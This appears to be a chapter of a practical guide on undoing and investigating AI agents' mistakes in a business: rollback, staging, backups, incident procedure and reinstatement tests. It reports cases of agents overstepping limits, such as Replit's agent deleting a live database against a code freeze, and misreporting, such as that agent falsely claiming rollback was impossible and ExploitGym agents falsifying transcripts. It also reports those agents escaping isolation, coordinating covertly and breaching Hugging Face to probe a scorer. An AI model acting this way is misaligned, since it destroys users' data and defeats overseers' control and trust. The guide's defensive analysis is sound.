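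Restoring a snapshot also removes correct changes. If the department returns its ledger to Monday's state, it loses the record of Tuesday's payments, which the bank has already sent. The invoice agent would find those invoices marked unpaid and could pay them again. Staff have to re-enter Tuesday's payments from the bank statement before anyone restarts the agent.

The agent's text and memory must also match the restored system. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores them together with the system and adds information from the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) separates claims about the old state from lessons that remain useful. For the invoice agent, "invoice 20717 is paid" may have to be deleted, but "a time-out does not mean that a payment failed" should be kept.

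A transaction avoids some of this work by making a group of changes take effect together or not at all. Databases have long done this for their own records, but they can't withdraw an email once it has been sent. *Cordon* (2026) therefore stages external effects, holding them back until the whole task has passed its checks.

When an action has to take effect at once, the company can prepare a compensating action in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) pairs each tool operation with one that offsets it, so that software can work back through a failed task. Database researchers call a sequence of such pairs a saga, after a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. But a compensating action has its own permissions, dependencies and failures, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. An agent may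 have permission to charge a card but not to refund it. The company then has to give that permission to another program or to a person, preferably before a refund is needed.

Finally, a system can accept an action but wait before carrying it out. If it holds payments for an hour, staff have an hour to cancel them. The delay helps only if a person or program checks the queue during that hour.

### Reversing three connected steps

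Suppose the department has unwisely let the invoice agent change suppliers' bank details. A fraudster sends an invoice that looks like a regular supplier's but gives a new account number. At 2.00 pm the agent enters the new number in the supplier's record. At 2.01 it pays £4,800 into that account, and at 2.02 it emails the real supplier to confirm the payment. The supplier's clerk reads the email and releases a delivery that was being held until payment. The next morning the supplier phones to ask where the £4,800 is.

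The department should first stop the agent and block payments to the new account, or the agent may repeat a step while staff are reversing it. The usual rule is then to undo the last step first and work backwards. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that manages agents' actions as transactions, calls this reverse dependency order.

| Order of repair | Original step | Repair | Where it can fail |
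|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email to the supplier | Send a correction | The supplier has already released the delivery |
| 2 | Payment of £4,800 | Ask the bank to recall it | The fraudster has withdrawn the money |
| 3 | New bank details | Restore the old account number | Other payments have already used the new one |

The order matters because later steps rely on earlier ones. If somebody restored the bank details first, a program that looked up the account to recall the payment would find the real supplier's account and try to take the money from there. Correcting the email and recalling the payment don't depend on each other, so one person should phone the bank while another writes the correction.

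If the fraudster has emptied the account, the rollback fails at the payment. A program that stopped there would leave his account number in the supplier's record, where it could be used to pay the next invoice. The program should still restore the old number and refer the missing £4,800 to a person. *Atomix* labels each effect of an abandoned task as clean, leaked or unresolved, and reports the last two to the operator. The company will normally still owe the supplier, and the delivery is on its way.

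Staging would have prevented nearly all of this. The system would have held the new bank details, the payment and the email while an employee phoned the supplier on the number already on file. Once the supplier denied having changed banks, the system would have discarded all three.

Even when the check succeeds, a bank and an email server can't complete their actions in a single step. Mohammadi and colleagues note that a system has to release several irreversible actions one after another, and a failure in between leaves the task half done. It is better to release the payment before the email, because a failure then leaves the supplier paid without notice rather than notified of a payment that wasn't made.

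### 18,000 messages

The retailer whose AI sent more than 18,000 false refund and cancellation notices had far more to correct. Entrepreneur reports that Leeron Walter, the monitoring-software executive who described the case, told Bloomberg that the notices also prompted thousands of service requests. The AI sent more than 3,000 messages an hour, so about 500 customers would have received a false notice even if somebody had noticed the fault after ten minutes.

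The retailer could send each of them a correction, but a customer who believed the cancellation may have bought the product elsewhere, and one who expected the refund may have spent the money. A second wrong message would make matters worse, so a person should check the wording and the list of recipients before the correction goes out.

A half-hour delay in the outbox would have let staff delete those first 500 messages, if they had known about them. But a company often learns of such a fault from complaints, and a delay postpones the complaints too. The delay therefore needs a check that doesn't rely on customers. A program could compare each refund notice with the record of refunds and stop the queue at the first mismatch. Or the company could send 50 messages and hold the rest for an hour, so that a fault reaches 50 people instead of 18,000. Neither method suits a password reset, which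 is useless if it arrives an hour late.

Individual users have the same trouble. Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave an open-source agent access to his messaging app. He says it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts.

Mohammadi and colleagues measured how much it helps to hold messages back. In 500 trials, an agent's task included an email that should not go out because a later problem, such as a failed tool or a time-out, stopped the task.

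| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions afterwards | 400 |
| Return to a saved checkpoint and try again | 200 |
| Hold the email until the task is complete (*Atomix*) | 0 |
| *Atomix*, with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

In a matching set of trials where the email was supposed to go out, every method delivered all 500 emails. Two older techniques also let out no unwanted emails when set up to hold email back, so the holding explains the result more than *Atomix* itself does. The most worrying result for a deployer is in the last row, where the same software let out most of the unwanted emails because somebody had described the email tool to it incorrectly.

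### Measured tests of recovery

In 2024, Shishir Patil and colleagues argued for an undo function for agents in GoEX, their design for running autonomous applications built on language models. But *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of 435 works on long-running agents, found that only 27 include any rollback mechanism and that researchers have almost never measured whether recovery succeeds.

*UndoBench*, from October 2026, tests the fault that misled the invoice agent, in which a change goes through but the confirmation is lost. Sah and colleagues ran 12 workplace tasks in paired runs, one normal and one with the fault. Two small open models from Meta's Llama family completed 83.5 per cent of the normal runs. In the tasks they had completed normally, they recovered from the lost confirmation 46.7 per cent of the time. When the software simply retried, 53 per cent of trials produced a duplicate.

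Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did worse with simple retries, recovering in about 21 and 22 per cent of cases. A more capable model is evidently not enough, because the error message alone does not show whether the change went through.

An idempotency key supplies the missing information. It is a label that stays the same when the agent repeats a request, so the receiving system can recognise the repeat and ignore it. When only some of the receiving systems supported these keys, the commercial models recovered 33 per cent of the time. When Sah and colleagues added support to all 12 tasks, the figure rose to 97 per cent, with no duplicates. An accounts department should therefore ask whether its bank recognises repeated payment requests before spending money on a better model.

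Faults in the middle of a change were much harder to recover from. On the four tasks where this could be tested, neither retries nor keys for individual requests produced any recoveries. Software that inspected the system before trying again recovered 26 per cent of the time, but every success came from one task. In another, a leftover lock file blocked the repair. Software that can detect the damage also needs permission and a suitable tool to repair it.

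*UndoBench* did not test snapshots or compensating actions. Sah and colleagues left out snapshots partly because nobody can take a snapshot of an outside payment service. They also used simulated systems, and their 12 tasks are too few to predict how often a real department's agent would recover.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared several ways of undoing work on 30 simulated customer-service tasks, using GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Each tool call had a 30 per cent chance of a fault, far more than an ordinary office should expect. *Atomix* finished 17 tasks cleanly, returning to a checkpoint finished 16, and no other method finished more than two. In the other test, however, checkpoints let out 200 unwanted emails. A company whose agent only edits files could reasonably choose checkpoints, but one whose agent writes to customers should also hold the messages.

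### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing without his permission. On the ninth day the agent deleted the application's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's account.

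According to SaaStr, Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters were about the code freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) places his remark about eleven such warnings beside a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. In both accounts, he had told the agent not to change the code, and it changed the code anyway.

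When Lemkin then asked about recovery, the agent falsely replied that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July Lemkin posted that "the rollback did work", and Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. The Stack found that Replit's published instructions already described a rollback that covered database changes. A user who believed the agent could have lost data that was still recoverable.

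Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, according to NDTV, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. SaaStr reports that within 72 hours he had announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones and keep the agent out of the live ones by default. Replit would also improve its restore function, give the agent access to its documentation, and add a mode in which users could plan without changing anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the service also flags changes that could remove live data and lets users try them on a copy first.

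Separating the databases does the most to prevent another deletion, because it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. SaaStr still complained that users couldn't enforce a code freeze. Access to the documentation should make the agent's answers about recovery more accurate, but a company should get those answers from the documentation itself or from a test.

### Backups the agent cannot delete

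Lemkin could recover because an earlier version of his data had survived. In April 2026, according to the vendor SureBright, another developer's coding agent deleted his company's live database and every backup in less than nine seconds. SureBright tells the story second-hand and does not name the company, but if the login that can change the data can also delete the backups, one mistake can remove both.

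The accounts department should keep at least one copy under a separate account for which the agent has no credentials. That account should block everyone, including administrators, from deleting a copy before a fixed date, since the agent might be using an administrator's login. The copies have to last long enough for the department to discover a fault. If it reviews a sample of payments every week but checks suppliers' balances only every quarter, seven days of copies won't be enough for a fault that only the quarterly check would find.

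A backup that nobody has tried to restore may be incomplete, or nobody may remember its password. The consultancy Bain writes of an untested stop-and-rollback procedure that "at best, it's a hope". Bain offers no data for this, but the reasoning is sound, because a program's report that it saved a file doesn't show that anyone can use the file.

An engineer who did not set up the backup could test it by restoring the ledger on a separate machine, using only the written instructions, and comparing the result with the bank statement. The test should produce two figures that database engineers already use. The recovery point is how much recent work the company would lose, which is 15 hours of entries if the backup ran at midnight and the failure came at 3 pm. The recovery time is how long the restore takes, during which the business may be unable to work. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went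 haywire at tech company*, reports that the founder of PocketOS, whose software mainly serves car rental companies, described 30 hours of chaos after an AI agent's error.

The test also needs to run on a copy of realistic size. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, describes a user named Yue who tried an agent on a dummy inbox before letting it work on her real one. The real inbox was so large that the agent lost its original instruction, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it. A restore that works on 100 ledger entries could also fail on a million. Repeating the test helps too, but slowly, since ten successful restores in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in four.

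### Does easy undo make people careless?

Staff who know they can reverse whatever an agent does may give it work without thinking and check less of its output. Lemkin went back to Replit on 19 July, the day he reported that the rollback had worked, and by his account the agent broke another code freeze the next day. He is only one user, and he soon concluded that the service was not ready for commercial software. Nobody seems to have tested whether a reliable undo function makes managers less careful with agents.

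Checking less is sometimes the right decision. DeBardeleben argues that the case for trusting a system should depend on what it can change and how hard the change is to undo. Suppose an agent edits draft reports, one edit in 100 is wrong, and a wrong edit takes ten minutes to find and reverse. Repairs then take an average of six seconds per edit, while reading each one might take a minute, so it is sensible for a manager to read only a few.

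Payments to new bank accounts are different. If one in 1,000 goes to a fraudster and the company never recovers the £4,800, the average loss is £4.80 per payment. A five-minute phone call to the supplier costs less than £2 at a wage of £20 an hour, so the clerk should make the call every time. An undo button on the payment screen would change this only if it could get money back from a fraudster.

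The objection is strongest where one person delegates the work and somebody else repairs the damage. At the consumer electronics company in Walter's other story, a marketing employee's pricing mistake kept the customer-service team busy for weeks. If marketing can reset the price in a minute, the mistake may look minor to marketing. The company could charge the hours spent on repairs to the department that runs the agent. The charge works as a deterrent because it falls on a manager with a budget to protect, and it gives her a reason to check, before she approves the next agent, which of its actions the company can undo.

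## The procedure that replaces a disciplinary case

Suppose an AI agent pays a £4,800 invoice twice, and the supplier phones the accounts department to report it. If a clerk had made this mistake, her manager could follow the Acas Code. The agent needs a different procedure because other instances share its fault, and one of them could pay another supplier twice within hours.

### Nine steps

| Step | Input | Who decides | Condition for moving on |
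|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the agent and its copies | A complaint, an alert or an odd bank entry | Whoever is on duty | No instance or credential can make a payment |
| 2. Preserve evidence | Logs, saved memory, prompt and model versions | IT security | Copies sit where neither the agent nor its owner can change them |
| 3. Notify those affected | A first list of suppliers and payments | Head of accounts, with legal advice | Everyone who needs to protect themselves knows |
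| 4. Reconstruct events | Preserved records and the bank's own | An investigator from outside the department | The timeline covers every payment and lists any gaps |
| 5. Find the causes | The timeline and interviews | The investigator, with an engineer | Restoring the suspected cause brings the fault back, and removing it stops the fault |
| 6. Repair the harm | The list of losses | Head of accounts | The company has recovered, compensated or written off each loss |
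| 7. Decide what changes | The investigator's findings | Finance director for the system, a separate manager for staff | Each cause has a remedy, a person in charge and a date |
| 8. Test | The changed agent and the failed case | Someone who did not build the remedy | The agent meets a pass mark set beforehand |
| 9. Restore authority in stages | Test results, then live results | Head of accounts, with the finance director's agreement | Each stage meets its own pass mark |

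The person on duty should be able to stop the agent on reasonable suspicion, without finding a director first. A false alarm only means that the department has to make payments by hand for some hours, whereas suspending a clerk can hurt her even if she did nothing wrong.

Stopping an agent can destroy evidence, because the text an instance was working from may disappear when it shuts down. The department can usually avoid this by revoking the agent's credentials, copying the text and then ending the instance. If copying would leave the agent able to make payments, the department stops the agent first.

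The steps also overlap. The department should contact the supplier on Monday and can ask for its money back long before anyone knows why the agent paid twice.

Finding the causes takes longest. Besides establishing that the agent misread a time-out, somebody has to explain why the payment program accepted the second request and why the supplier noticed the duplicate payment before the department did. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, wants investigators of serious incidents to ask which safeguards were active and whether the planned remedies would deal with the root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and narrower ones to provide basic facts sooner. An accounts department needs much less time to investigate one duplicate payment, but it may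 have to pay invoices by hand until it finds the causes.

### Who gets a hearing

The agent needs no notice, companion or right of appeal on its own behalf, because it loses no wages or reputation if the decision is wrong. But the company could lose a useful tool, so the head of accounts should be able to ask for a review if, say, the investigator has blamed the agent for a fault in the bank's system.

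Employees drawn into the inquiry do need those protections. The investigator will want to interview the clerk who started the run, the supervisor who approved it and the engineer who connected the agent to the bank. If their answers suggest that one of them knew the duty and had the information, time and power to prevent the payment, the company can open a separate disciplinary case under the Acas Code. The evidence it gives that person should include the log entries it relies on, because an approval recorded under the supervisor's number may have come from a colleague using his screen.

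People will say less to an investigator if they think each interview starts a disciplinary case. The company can't promise that nobody will face one, but it can tell interviewees beforehand how it may use their answers.

### Graded restriction

Employers have warnings, final warnings and dismissal, and some designers want similar escalating sanctions for agents. *Deliberative Curation* proposes a warning, a rate limit, a suspension and a ban. Its protocol requires the system to enforce these as access controls, so they don't depend on the agent remembering them. The protocol also treats a broken agent differently from a hostile one. For the invoice agent, that would distinguish a misread time-out from a run taken over by a fraudster's text. Both require an immediate stop but different repairs.

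*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or company. Software would check the agent's authority each time it acted. After a breach, the agent's standing would narrow in proportion, and a remedy would restore it.

| Restriction | Harm it contains | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | None | The agent's later output changes, or its owner acts on the warning |
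| Rate limit | Part of it, by slowing the agent down | Someone uses the extra time to find the fault |
| Suspension | All of it, while the suspension lasts | If it ends on a fixed date, that something has changed by then |
| Ban | All of it, from that agent | The owner can't register the same agent under a new name |
| Narrower standing | Whatever lies outside the remaining authority | The remedy has removed the fault |

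An AI agent's suspension should end when somebody has repaired and tested it. A fixed period makes some sense for a clerk, who can think about what happened and come back more careful, but an unchanged agent will come back with the same fault.

An agent's restriction should be proportionate to the harm it could still do, whereas a fair employer bases a clerk's penalty on what the clerk did. A single duplicate payment of £4,800 is a small breach, but it may reveal a fault that affects every time-out. A much larger loss may come from a fault that an engineer removed the same afternoon. Compensation helps the supplier but doesn't make the agent less likely to pay twice again.

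A good track record can also hide the problem. *Deliberative Curation* scores an agent's reputation as α ÷ (α + β). Both values start at 1, and α goes up by one for each good result and β by one for each bad result. An agent with 3,000 correct payments and one duplicate would score 3,001 ÷ 3,003, or 0.999, even if it would mishandle every future time-out.

Neither proposal has much supporting evidence yet. The simulation of *Deliberative Curation* never triggered the graded sanctions, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions. Their scheme would be most useful between companies. The accounts department can change its own agent's permissions without it, but a supplier dealing with that agent could benefit from a register that showed the restriction.

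### A test for reinstatement

Suppose an engineer has rewritten the invoice agent's instructions and added a check to the payment program. The tester first replays the failed case on a copy of the ledger, using the same invoice and model version and a simulated bank that times out as the real one did. The version without the engineer's changes should fail at least some of the time. If it never does, the replay has left out whatever caused the fault.

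Passing the replay once proves little, because a language model's output varies between runs. If an agent mishandles a time-out with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, it passes *n* replays in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| True failure rate per time-out | Passes 1 replay | Passes 10 | Passes 30 | Passes 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | almost never | almost never |
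| 10% | 90% | 35% | 4% | almost never |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 5% |

An agent that still fails one time in ten will pass a single replay nine times out of ten. The check in the payment program needs fewer repetitions because ordinary code should give the same result for the same input, but the tester still has to try it on different inputs.

Those variants could include a payment the bank never received, a ledger that is offline, two instances working on one invoice, and a supplier who sends two genuine invoices for £4,800. The last is needed because an agent that refuses any repeat payment would pass the replay but leave a genuine invoice unpaid. Someone should also keep a few variants secret from the engineer, or the remedy may work only on the listed cases. The tester should score what reached the simulated bank and ignore the agent's report.

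The agent can then go back to work with reduced permissions. It might prepare payments for a month while the clerk makes them, then pay up to £500 itself, then up to £5,000. Staff should keep simulating time-outs throughout, as in the agent's first trial. The live stages can reveal problems the remedy has caused, such as genuine invoices stuck in a queue, and the low limits reduce the harm they do.

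### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion is the best-documented case of a company taking its own agents through such a procedure, and of what happens when it restarts them too soon. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a target program in a specified way and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag.

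Many of the agents had no realistic way to succeed. According to OpenAI's technical report, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

Each agent was meant to work alone, without internet access. But all of them could use an internal service for installing software, which was connected to the internet, and agents used it to exchange messages and to reach the internet themselves. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

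| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After a security alert, on-call staff advise that the test run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and build a new message board |
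| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

On 5 and 6 July OpenAI rightly preserved the service's storage, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness it had found and told the service's maker about it. But the rebuilt service could still reach the internet, and the agents still had tasks they couldn't solve. The staff who answered the June alert had noticed the message board, but the leaders handling the July incident weren't aware of it or its significance. OpenAI had repaired one weakness and gone straight to restoring authority, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

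Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely concedes this and is now writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. The need for these rules suggests that the on-call staff had no clear rule in June. If so, it would be hard to justify disciplining them for their advice.

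#### Stopping every copy

OpenAI discovered its own part in the intrusion almost by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether it had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, after an alert on its own systems, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

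Responders then shut down the test, cut off outbound traffic, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. By 23 July staff reported that all work with the main model's family had stopped and that its weights were locked away. On 29 July they found and shut down one more version. Even the developer needed more than a week to find every copy, so a company should keep its list of agents up to date.

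#### Reconstructing what happened

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used AI agents to reconstruct the attack against it from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because the logs were full of attack commands. It switched to an open model on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later timeline that matches the agents' own logs with platform logs.

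Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. These were far too many to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified a small part of the record. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that no attempt it observed changed the logs its monitors ultimately receive. The two findings may concern different records, but an investigator would be unwise to rely on a transcript alone when the agent could have altered it.

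The inquiry was only partly independent. OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. The scope excluded OpenAI's planned repairs, so the conclusions don't cover them. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they made some judgement calls partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, though they stand by their conclusions.

#### Disagreement about the cause

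Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the attack was mainly an effort to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most agents already had the right flag. In their messages, they treated it as insufficient because a published description of the test mentioned a further check on how an agent had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents gained no score by breaking into another company.

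Hiding the solutions better would help if the agents were looking for solutions, but would do little if they were investigating a scorer. OpenAI also attributes the behaviour to training that had sometimes rewarded workarounds, and to the agents' tendency to keep trying. It plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. An invoice agent needs a similar way to stop, such as a tool for referring an invoice to the clerk, with the referral counted as finishing the task.

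#### What OpenAI paused, and its terms for resuming

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. It later paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, while staff ran smaller ones to look for misbehaviour and check the safeguards. The company's later *Path to Astra* dates that run's restart to 28 August.

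OpenAI resumed other research one workload at a time, setting conditions for each on network access, monitoring and review. For its more capable models, it now requires a program to monitor the written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools. If the program raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

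OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That result comes from replaying the failed case, which OpenAI had already used to improve the monitor, so it is weak evidence about the next case. OpenAI also found that its agents could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Even if a hundredfold reduction had cut the number of attacking agents from 700 to seven, seven might still have been enough for the breach, because a single agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others.

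### The Medicare portal and the duty to tell people

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' involvement on the day it found the evidence. It was much slower in another case. On 18 June 2026, its agents accessed a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme that mainly covers older people. OpenAI knew about this in August and told the government on 10 September.

The 84-day delay had two parts with different remedies. OpenAI took at least six weeks to become aware of the access, and better monitoring could shorten that time. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it became aware. Shortening this second part calls instead for a named person who decides whom to tell, and a deadline that doesn't depend on the investigation being finished.

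Establishing what the agents had done may have taken some of those days. But a system's owner can start checking logs and changing passwords as soon as it knows the date and the account involved. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July shows that a first notice needs little information. The company said it did not yet know which model was behind the attack or whether customers' data was affected, advised users to replace their access tokens, and promised to contact anyone affected.

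### What carries over to an ordinary employer

Both cases concern a developer's own agents. OpenAI could lock away a model's weights and change how it trained the next one, but the accounts department can do neither. The Hugging Face agents were also taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often an invoice agent will break into other systems.

The weak points in the containment are more ordinary. An agent with no internet access used a service that had it. Similarly, an invoice agent that can't send email might write to a shared folder whose contents another program emails to suppliers every night. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends the familiar precautions of least privilege, short-lived credentials, and monitoring machine accounts for unusual behaviour. It also warns companies that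 their investigation tools may not work on real attack records, as Hugging Face discovered halfway through an emergency.

An employer depends on its provider for part of the evidence. Its contract should require the provider to preserve records on request, to identify the model version that was running, and to report promptly if it learns that the agent has accessed something it shouldn't have. Without that reporting requirement, an employer could end up like the government, which wasn't told until September that an outsider's agent had been in its systems in June.

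Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK counterpart, an employer normally has 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the invoice agent emails a salary list to a supplier on a Friday afternoon and the clerk notices at five o'clock, the deadline is five o'clock on Monday. The department therefore needs to know before the weekend who decides whether to report the breach, and who does so if the head of accounts is on holiday.
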